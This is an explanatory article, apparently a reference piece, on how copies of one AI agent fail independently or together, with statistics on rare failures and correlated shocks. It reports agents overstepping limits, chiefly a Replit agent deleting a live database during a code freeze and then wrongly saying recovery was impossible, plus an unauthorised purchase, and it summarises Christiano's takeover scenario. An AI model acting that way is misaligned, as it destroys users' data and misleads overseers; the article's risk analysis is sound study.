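# Independent and Correlated Failure Among Deployed Copies of an AI Agent

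## What does it mean for copies of an AI agent to fail independently or together?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using software tools to act as well as write. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition. The tools might be a command line, a web browser, an email account or a connection to a company's database. Businesses and private users run many such agents, often on the same few models, and all of them sometimes make mistakes. These mistakes may happen separately, for unrelated reasons, or a common cause may make a large share of the agents fail at once. The average rate of mistakes can be the same in both cases.

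### One file, many instances

A language model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Running the model does not change the file, so any number of computers can hold the same file and each can serve many users. In April 2024, when users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 model had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all load one unchanging file and serve every instance from it, in a comment preserved on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. This arrangement also means that any flaw in the file is present on every server.

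An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. It has its own task and context: the instructions it started with, the conversation so far, the files it has read and whatever its tools have returned. All the agent instances deployed at one time make up a fleet, which may run on one model or several. Fleets of millions are plausible. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks, though these may not all have been running at once or on one model.

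Copies of an AI agent with identical weights can still act independently, because they work on different tasks and because the software usually picks each fragment of text at random, using probabilities the model produces from the context. Even in the same situation, one copy might check for a backup before deleting a table while another does not. But in any given situation, every copy has the same probability of taking each action.

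Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how the company wants its models to behave, says the model should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The passage is about users' intentions (a few of the thousand may mean harm), but the reasoning applies equally to mistakes. A poor judgement about when it is safe to overwrite a file is also a policy, and it applies wherever that situation comes up.

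### Two fleets with the same average

If each of one million instances in a fleet has a 1 in 100,000 chance a day of destroying something it should have left alone, the fleet will average ten such failures a day. The figures are invented for easy arithmetic.

If the failures are independent, there will be between five and fifteen on most days, and a day with thirty would occur less than once in a thousand years. People can plan for a low, predictable rate like that. Someone can restore the lost files, an insurer can work out a premium, and the developer has a steady supply of cases to study.

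Now suppose that instances fail only in one unusual situation, which the whole fleet encounters about once in a thousand days, and that one instance in a hundred then does something destructive. On that day, 10,000 instances fail. The average is still ten failures a day, and the chance that a particular instance fails on a particular day is still one in 100,000. But there is about a seven in ten chance that a whole year passes without a failure, which would leave the operator with a spotless record and no failures to learn from.

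Two instances fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has. This is true of the fleet with the daily trickle. In the other fleet, one failure means that the bad day has come, so the probability of failure for any other instance rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100. Pairwise correlation measures how much more often two instances fail together than they would by chance, on a scale where 0 means uncorrelated and 1 means they always fail together. It is only about 0.01 for the fleet with the bad day, because even on that day 99 in 100 instances behave properly. In most settings people would round that to zero, but here it accounts for the difference between a day with ten failures and a day with ten thousand.

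Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They prefer predictable failures, which makes sense for someone who uses one agent and can learn not to give it the tasks it gets wrong. For a fleet, predictable failures can be worse, because if a hundred thousand instances get the same bad task on the same morning and nobody has found the problem beforehand, they all fail together.

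### What one failure looks like

Failures here are destructive actions that an agent takes while trying to do its job, without any aim of gaining power. The agent deletes records, overwrites files, spends money or disables a service, either because it thought the step would help finish the task or because it misread the situation. In a 2026 investigation of security incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic used "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

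Small examples of agent failure are easy to find. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, someone other than the agent's owner pressed it to delete an email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole mail account, got that person's approval, and lost access to its mail. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It includes only cases where the agent knowingly overstepped, so it excludes honest mistakes, which can do just as much damage.

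In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles.

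SaaStr later published its own account of the deletion. The app kept its test data and live data in a single database, which nobody at the company had realised. When the agent's queries came back empty during a work session, it responded by running destructive commands. By then, the company had told it eleven times, in capital letters, to leave the code alone. In later messages, the agent attributed the deletion to panic, but models produce such explanations on request after the event, so this is weak evidence about the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion.

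The agent also said that recovery was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin, who discovered on 19 July that the rollback worked. SaaStr describes the false statement as deception, but its own account contains a more mundane explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

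The damage was modest. One company lost a few thousand records and recovered them within days because its founder kept trying. But much of what went wrong was not specific to Lemkin. According to SaaStr, Replit apps at that time generally used one database for both testing and live customers, so the same accident could have happened to other customers. Only the trigger, a run of empty query results, was confined to his session. If a fault at Replit had made every customer's queries come back empty in the same hour, many instances would have faced the same misleading evidence with the same permissions. Nobody knows how many would have done what Lemkin's did. It might have been one in ten or one in ten thousand. All the affected customers would have wanted a rollback on the same afternoon.

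### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

People who raise this worry usually cite a phrase from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In 2019 he described a future in which AI systems run much of the economy, the police and the armed forces, and argued that at some point "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". He expected the catastrophe to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a local shock causes a few systems to fail. Their misbehaviour makes conditions more unusual, so more systems face situations unlike those they met in training and fail too, and frightened people add to the failures.

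Recoverability was central because Christiano was writing about influence-seeking systems, which training has accidentally shaped to gain and keep influence. As long as people can repair any failure, such a system does best by being useful, since misbehaviour only gets it corrected. Once a joint failure is beyond repair, the system no longer has that reason to behave well. So in his story, whether people can recover affects how the systems behave, as well as how bad the outcome is. He also worried that people who were good at catching small failures might never see a medium-sized one as a warning.

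One reader asked why the most influential systems, which would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, would not police each other. Another complained that the account never distinguished shocks that people could recover from from those they could not. The first objection does not apply to reckless agents, which have no influence to protect. The vagueness about recovery is still a problem, and fixing it would take figures on backups, repair times and staff.

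Much of this story still holds if the systems don't seek influence. They can fail without any motive when conditions move outside the range they can handle. Recoverability still matters, but it depends on capacity, because somebody has to notice the damage, stop the agents and restore what they destroyed, and people and backups are limited. AI may do some of that work too. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano remarked that one badly behaved system is generally not a problem in a world full of AI, because other systems can oppose it or flag the trouble for humans to correct. That protection is much weaker if the other systems have the same flaw and it makes them fail at the same time.

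Other things being equal, a mass failure of reckless agents should be easier to recover from than the one Christiano had in mind. An agent that has wrecked a database by mistake has no motive to keep it wrecked, so it has no reason to resist a shutdown to prevent its repair.

### Shared cause, contagion and coordination

In the same talk, Christiano gave several reasons why failures might coincide. The most capable systems might all have the same problem; an outside shock might weaken human control; misbehaviour by some systems might convince others that a takeover would succeed; or systems might deliberately signal to one another that it was time to act. Treating these causes as one does little harm in a story about takeover, but they should be separated when studying reckless failure because they call for different evidence and remedies.

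Suppose forty wedding guests miss work on Monday. They may all have eaten the same bad fish, one of them may have brought the flu and spread it, or they may have agreed to take the day off.

For AI agents, a shared cause of failure is anything that raises the failure probability of many instances at once. The plainest example is instances with the same weights encountering the same situation. They can fail together without communicating, so isolating them from each other would not prevent it.

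With contagion, one agent's failure makes another's more likely, through a message, a shared file or a database that the first has damaged. Shapira and colleagues observed unsafe practices spreading between agents during a two-week laboratory trial of six agents, which had email and chat accounts and could rewrite their own instruction files. The researchers set out to show that such failures exist, so the trial doesn't measure how common they are. The agents ran on two different models, and agents don't need the same weights to pass on a bad practice. Contagion does require a link between agents, and it usually takes time, which gives an operator the chance to isolate the agents that have already failed.

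Agents coordinate deliberately when each acts because of what it expects the others to do, like people who agree to take the same Monday off. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, where joining in is a reasonable strategy only if the others join too. Deliberate coordination requires a common aim and some estimate of what the other systems intend, but an agent can delete a database to get past an error message without either. Evidence that agents do not scheme together is therefore reassuring about takeover, but we can learn very little from it about whether thousands of them could make the same mistake in the same hour.

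Real incidents may well involve both a shared cause and contagion. A faulty update could cause a thousand agents to corrupt the records they maintain, and other agents that rely on those records would then fail too. Pairwise correlation measures only how often instances fail together, so it cannot distinguish the two. Timing and logs are more useful. Failures that begin within the same minute among agents that have never been in contact suggest a shared cause, while failures that spread from one agent to those it has written to suggest contagion.

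## How does a tiny failure rate become a near-certainty over millions of actions?

A per-action failure rate is the probability that a single action by an agent is a harmful failure. If that rate is one in a million, someone whose agent takes 300 actions a week would wait more than sixty years, on average, for the first failure, but a fleet of a million such agents would have about 300 failures a week. Chatbots already work at volumes like this. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

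### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the per-action failure rate, and suppose for now that actions fail independently. Each action succeeds with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so n actions all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to exp(−np), so the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − exp(−np). Only the product np matters, and np is simply the expected number of failures. This is a special case of the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k failures as exp(−np) × (np)ᵏ / k!. For a failure rate of one in a million:

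| Actions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In the first two rows the chance is almost the same as np, but after that np is noticeably larger. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day at a failure rate of one in a million, and equate the chance of at least one harmful output a day with np, which is 1. But np is the average number of harmful outputs per day. More than a third of days would have none, and about a quarter would have two or more.

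The expected number of failures is easier to work with because it is n times p whether or not the failures are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this multiplication to turn test results into expected incidents under three definitions of failure. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, while the broadest also includes gibberish and failures to refuse. Anyone counting agent failures must similarly decide whether a deletion counts if a backup restores the data. A count also gives a lost draft the same weight as a lost company database.

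### What a clean test record rules out

Nobody knows p in advance. Developers estimate it by running tests and counting failures, and for a rare failure the count is usually zero.

Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests. A model with failure rate p would do this with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.003, or 0.3%. A model with any higher failure rate would pass every test less than one time in twenty, so the tests exclude those rates at the usual 95% confidence. For n tests, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

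So even if an agent passes a thousand tests without failing, it could still fail once in 400 actions, or 2,500 times in a million. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

A test that turns up no failures does not establish a model's failure rate, as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, the small open model Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it writes a plain equality test, because the time such a test takes can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically turned up no failures, either in the original model or in a version with extra training to write secure code. Establishing that the training had helped required a few hundred thousand runs.

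Some published safety evaluations report zero failures. One study found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs, but by the rule of three, that excludes only rates above about 0.11% at 95% confidence. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that even a million runs without a failure leave an upper limit of 5.3 in a million, at a stricter confidence level. Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it. They calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% of its value takes ten million runs.

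A single test can miss failures that appear when the same request is repeated. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect the same in ordinary use, with events that developers never observed becoming prominent after release.

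### Why a single rate misleads

So far we have treated p as the same small risk for every action. In practice, a model may be almost perfectly reliable in most situations and quite unreliable in a few.

Kim and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 variants of each. In three cases, a single value accounted for most of a model's failures on one problem. On a coffee recipe problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math's failures occurred when the ratio involved one cup of water, which the model tended to convert needlessly into 16 teaspoons. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 35 appeared in 81% of failures on one problem. These are the most striking cases. The researchers also counted a failure only when repeated runs did not produce a correct majority answer, which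 filters out one-off errors, so failures in single runs would be more spread out.

The wording of a request also affects the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one abusive request to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance rose from about one in seven million to one in 700.

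If every action meets a new, randomly chosen situation, the formula still works with the average failure rate, but that average is hard to measure. Suppose an agent is safe except in one situation in 2,000, where it fails half the time. Its average failure rate is one in 4,000. A test suite of 1,000 random situations will miss the bad one about six times in ten. If it does, running each situation 100 times gives 100,000 clean runs, and applying the rule of three to all of them would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, when the true rate is about eight times that. The extra runs only repeat the same 1,000 situations, so the upper limit should still be 3 in 1,000.

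### Forecasting from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) makes use of this unevenness. It measures each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour, because a single clean answer reveals very little about how close the model came to failing. Two queries might both produce clean answers in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the other has one of one in fifty.

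Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest probability tends to rise with the number of queries, because a bigger sample includes stranger ones. Jones and colleagues asked whether it rises regularly enough to forecast the worst query's probability in a large deployment from a small test.

Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because most are close to zero and none can exceed 1. So the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. The scores keep the queries in the same order but have no upper or lower limit.

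The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong with the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with the way language models improve with more training. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line for high scores:

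log(share above the score) = a × score + b, where a is negative.

The paper fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Roughly 1/n of all queries should score above the worst of n queries, so the forecast score for that worst query is −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from its previous line.) Reversing the conversion turns this score into a probability, exp(−exp(−score)).

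In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries finds that the top 1% of scores begins at −2, an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and the top 0.1% begins at −1, or 6.6%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 1 to the highest expected score. The worst of 10,000 queries should score about 0, a 37% chance of failure, and the worst of 100,000 should score about 1, or 69%. A test in which no query failed more than about 7% of the time would therefore lead to a forecast that, among 100,000 queries in deployment, at least one fails more often than not.

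To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 hazardous chemical and biological topics. They divided these into small mock tests, mostly of 100 to 1,000 queries, and mock deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024. For comparison they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from that, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast of the extremes. The table gives the average error in powers of ten:

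| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were so small that this rarely matters, as when the forecast is one in a billion instead of one in 50 billion. For the worst query, the average errors in plain probability were below 0.02, and the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

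The direction of the errors matters more for safety, because an underestimate makes a model look ready for release when it isn't. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%.

The last row of the table is the formula for the chance of at least one failure when each query has its own failure probability p. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is especially risky.

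Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but captures only a narrow kind of failure. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for key information. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten. In a test closer to agent use, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, with multiple-choice questions on whether to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. This is encouraging, but answering a multiple-choice question is very different from running a destructive command, and none of the questions tested recklessness.

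The forecast uses only ten points, so a few unusual queries in the test can change it a lot. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) finds that the forecast usually over-predicts, which is the safer direction. It can under-predict when deployment contains a rare situation with a high failure rate that the test happened to miss. The agent that fails in one situation in 2,000 presents this problem, because a straight line through ten ordinary queries doesn't reveal that situation.

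### Estimating rare outputs with fewer runs

Measuring a small elicitation probability by sampling the model directly takes thousands of runs for each query. Several methods published in 2026 need fewer runs because they use importance sampling, an old statistical technique for studying rare events. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, samples from it, and weights each failure by the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely to produce a certain bad output, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the original rate, as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

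Angell and colleagues steer the model towards unsafe answers by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 samples per query, so it could not check estimates for much rarer failures. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. The experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason at length first, whereas an agent takes many steps.

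When Liu and colleagues tried the method with 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, its estimates were off by 31% to 129% in three categories of harm. Their own method samples only from the original model, but periodically duplicates the partial answers that look most likely to end badly, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to match. Its errors ranged from 14% to 26%. It also works better if someone later broadens the definition of failure. In a test on a very small story-writing model, reusing the steered samples for a broader definition gave an estimate less than half the true rate, because they had been steered toward the original definition.

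A more basic weakness of importance sampling is that it can miss failures when a model can fail in several ways and the altered version strongly favors one of them. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) uses a related method that mixes the model with a less safe version and extrapolates back to the original. A commenter pointed out that the extrapolation can miss most of the insults if the less safe version says "numbskull" and the original would more often say "buffoon".

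Reichherzer and colleagues observed the same problem in code. On one programming task, none of the failing programs in their reference sample appeared among the altered model's failures, and importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 75. They prefer to measure how quickly failures become rarer as the model returns to its safer version, and extrapolate from there. This method came within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, but they tested it on only one model and short pieces of code.

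*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of much rarer events. The method retrains a copy of the model to make the event common, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original, and then applies importance weights. The tests covered 319 events with probabilities down to one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method took on average less than 1/800 of the computing time of plain sampling in the best-tested setting, including the retraining.

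Yang and colleagues cite an agent deleting a production database as a reason for their work, but most of the events they tested were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. They chose such events because they could check the true probability independently. Their models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. When the event required three words together, the largest saving fell to a factor of 35, and for the more common combinations the retraining took more compute than it saved. The method also cannot guarantee that it has found every way a failure can occur.

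An estimator can also return exactly zero, which is no more informative than a test with no failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking of two estimators could change with the size of the penalty for underestimates. Someone deciding whether to give agents access to hospital records might reasonably choose the estimator that tends to overestimate.

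### From one failure to many

These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given query, or whether a failure will occur somewhere in a deployment, but not how many instances will fail together. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure by multiplying probabilities across independently chosen queries, but many instances in a fleet may receive the same query.

They also assume that deployment queries differ from the test queries only in number. Past usage can be a good guide to ordinary days, but a shared failure may begin with conditions absent from earlier logs, such as an outage that makes every customer's database appear empty.

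The chance of at least one failure can also mislead. The two invented fleets from the previous section have the same average, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 99.995% in the fleet with independent failures and 0.1% in the one with the rare bad day. An operator who looked only at this probability would think the second fleet was about a thousand times safer.

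## How does correlation change the chance that many copies fail at once?

If each of the 10,000 instances in a fleet fails on 0.1% of days, an average of ten fail per day. If the failures are independent, between three and eighteen instances will fail on 99% of days, and 100 will in practice never fail on the same day.

A common shock is a rare event that makes a large share of the fleet fail in the same period. If a shock occurs on one day in 2,000 and gives every instance a 50% chance of failing, about 5,000 instances fail that day. Averaged over all days, these shocks account for 2.5 failures a day, so the fleet must have about 7.5 failures on an ordinary day to keep the overall average at ten.

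The chance of at least one shock in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)³⁶⁵, or about 17%. In a year without a shock, the operator sees an average of 7.5 failures a day, with only the variation expected from chance. The operator could not use those counts to distinguish this fleet from one with independent failures and a slightly better model.

### A failure probability that varies

Both versions of the fleet fit a model in which a hidden condition, shared by all the instances, sets the probability θ that each instance fails on a given day. The condition could be an outage, a faulty update or an unusual request that reaches many users at once. Given θ, the instances fail independently. Without the shock, θ is 0.001 every day. With the shock, θ is about 0.00075 on ordinary days and 0.5 on one day in 2,000.

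On a given day, two instances both fail with probability θ². Averaged over days, this probability is the mean of θ², which equals the square of θ's mean plus its variance. So if θ varies, pairs fail together more often than they would if failures were independent, and the excess equals the variance of θ. In the example, a given pair would fail together on one day in a million if failures were independent. With the common shock, the pair fails together on about one day in 8,000, because it has a one in four chance of both failing on each shock day.

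The pairwise correlation follows from this excess. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, study repeated attempts by one model at the same question, and their formula carries over directly. If s is the mean of θ, then

correlation = variance of θ / [s × (1 − s)].

The denominator, s × (1 − s), is the largest variance θ could have with mean s. θ would have that variance if, each day, either no copies or all copies failed. For the fleet with the common shock, the variance of θ is 0.0001246 and s × (1 − s) is 0.000999, so the correlation is about 0.12.

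### Separately written programs

The link between varying difficulty and joint failure comes from research on software for jobs such as flight control. Engineers had long made hardware more reliable by installing several copies of a component, which mostly wear out at different times. For software, they considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this improves reliability less than it seems to.

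They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program. For each input, some share of those programmers' versions would give a wrong answer, and this share corresponds to θ. Even if a project picks its teams at random and the teams work separately, their programs will, on average, fail together more often than they would if failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

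Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each has a 40% chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60% chance under another. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In Eckhardt and Lee's main software example, 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. The average failure rate is about two in 10,000. Two versions would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, although their pairwise correlation would be only about 0.03. Getting the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee assumed this distribution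 of difficulty because nobody had measured it. They also found that adding versions makes the majority vote worse on inputs that more than half of the versions get wrong.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper on the same problem, calls their work the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity. However, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that Littlewood and Miller's later theory allows for better results from redundancy when the differences in method are well chosen.

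Copies of one AI model should be more likely to fail together than programs written by different people. Programmers have different blind spots, so an input that one team's program mishandles may be easy for another's. Copies of a model have the same blind spots, and if the software always picks the most likely text, two copies in the same situation will do almost exactly the same thing.

But the copies fail together only if they meet the situation at about the same time. If hard tasks reach different instances on different days, θ for the whole fleet barely changes, and the failures are spread out over time even though every copy has the same weakness. The correlation in a fleet therefore depends on both the model and how work is distributed among the copies.

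### The part of the risk that stays

What happens to the share of the fleet that fails on a given day as the fleet grows? This share varies for two reasons. Even with θ fixed, luck decides which of the N instances fail, and this adds a variance of θ(1 − θ)/N. And θ itself changes from day to day. The two parts add up:

variance of the share = average of θ(1 − θ) / N + variance of θ.

Writing ρ for the correlation and substituting its definition gives

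variance of the share = (1 − ρ) × s(1 − s) / N + ρ × s(1 − s).

The term containing N shrinks as the fleet grows, because chance differences between instances average out. The other term, the variance floor, equals the correlation times the variance of a single instance, and adding instances does not lower it.

With 10,000 instances and the common shock, almost all of the variance in the share of instances that fail each day is already variance that adding more instances would not reduce. The standard deviation of the daily count is about 112 failures, compared with 3.2 if failures were independent. A fleet of a million would average 1,000 failures a day with or without the shock, but the standard deviation would be about 11,000 with it and 32 without it.

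Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found such a floor among AI traders. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed from each model's trades the part explained by the gap between the price and the true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about one half. The study used different models, not copies of one, and measured variance in the size of trades, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often agents break things. But the variance followed the formula closely as the researchers added models.

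### How many agents is a fleet worth?

A fleet of N correlated agents has the same variance in its failure share as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of agents:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Bay and Yearick credit the idea to Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys. Interviewing five people from one household is less informative than interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to resemble each other.

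As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. For the fleet with the common shock, 1/ρ is about eight, so its 10,000 instances are equivalent to about eight independent ones. Seven instances are equivalent to about four independent ones, and the other 9,993 add only about four more. The million-instance fleet described at the start of this reference had a correlation of 0.01, which looked negligible, but it is equivalent to only about 100 independent agents.

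Bay and Yearick point out that the formula requires only the average correlation over all pairs of instances, so it can also describe a fleet in which some instances resemble each other more than others do.

The effective number describes only the variance of the failure share, so it can't be used to work out the chance of a mass failure. If eight independent agents each failed on 0.1% of days, at least half of them would fail together about once in 14 billion days. In the fleet with an effective number of eight, about half the agents fail together once in 2,000 days. An estimate based on the effective number would therefore be too low by a factor of several million.

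### Same average, same correlation, different worst days

The common-shock model allows only two kinds of day. Statisticians often prefer a smoother alternative, the beta-binomial, in which θ can take any value between 0 and 1 and follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The mean failure rate is α/(α + β) and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), so these two values are enough to fit the model. To match the 10,000-instance fleet, α must be about 0.007 and β about 7.01.

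*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* has another model with a single correlation parameter.

In the 2026 paper's model, all agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and otherwise succeed or fail independently. In the example, the whole fleet would then fail on a fraction ρ × s of days, or about one day in 8,000.

All three models can have the same average of ten failures a day and the same correlation of about 0.12. They therefore have the same variance and the same effective number. Their bad days are very different:

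| Failures in one day | Common shock | Shared outcome | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | one day in 2,000 | one day in 8,000 | one day in 65 |
| 1,000 or more | one day in 2,000 | one day in 8,000 | one day in 370 |
| 4,000 or more | one day in 2,000 | one day in 8,000 | one day in 17,000 |
| 6,000 or more | practically never | one day in 8,000 | one day in 390,000 |

Suppose the operator can handle anything short of 4,000 failures in a day. If the common-shock model is true, a day with 4,000 or more failures happens about once every five and a half years. An analyst who fitted a beta-binomial to the mean and correlation would expect one every 45 years. But the same analyst would overestimate the frequency of days with 1,000 or more failures by a factor of about five. Which model is more cautious therefore depends on how many failures the operator can handle.

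Someone with the full daily counts would soon reject the beta-binomial here, because it predicts no failures on about 95% of days, while the common-shock fleet nearly always has a few. But even a model that fits ordinary days well can be wrong about the chance that many copies fail at once. For a common shock, the correlation depends almost entirely on the shock's frequency multiplied by the square of the share of copies that fail. The correlation is about 0.12 whether a shock hits a fifth of the fleet on one day in 320, half of it on one day in 2,000, or all of it on one day in 8,000. Between shocks, these fleets differ only in having somewhat different numbers of scattered failures.

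Even with only three agents, failure rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. In one example, four kinds of day are equally likely: all three agents fail, only A fails, only B fails, or only C fails. Each agent fails on half of all days and each pair fails together on a quarter, exactly as if they were independent. But all three fail together on one day in four, compared with one in eight if they were independent. In a second example, the four equally likely kinds of day are one on which no agent fails and three on which a different pair fails. The failure rates and pairwise correlations are the same, but the three agents never all fail together.

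Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that, in general, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All of them were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a Gaussian copula, a tool from credit modelling, predicted 2.3% from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure shared by every model. Still, the gap between the observed and predicted rates grew as Chen added models, which is what a common shock would produce. If every model gets some of the same problems wrong, the chance that all models fail cannot fall below the share of those problems, however many models there are.

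Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a "single scalar correlation coefficient" could describe joint failures whose probability varies with the input. To estimate the chance of a mass failure, an operator needs to know how high the failure probability θ gets on the worst days and how often those days occur, but ordinary logs contain very little information about either.

### A simulated fleet and its buffer

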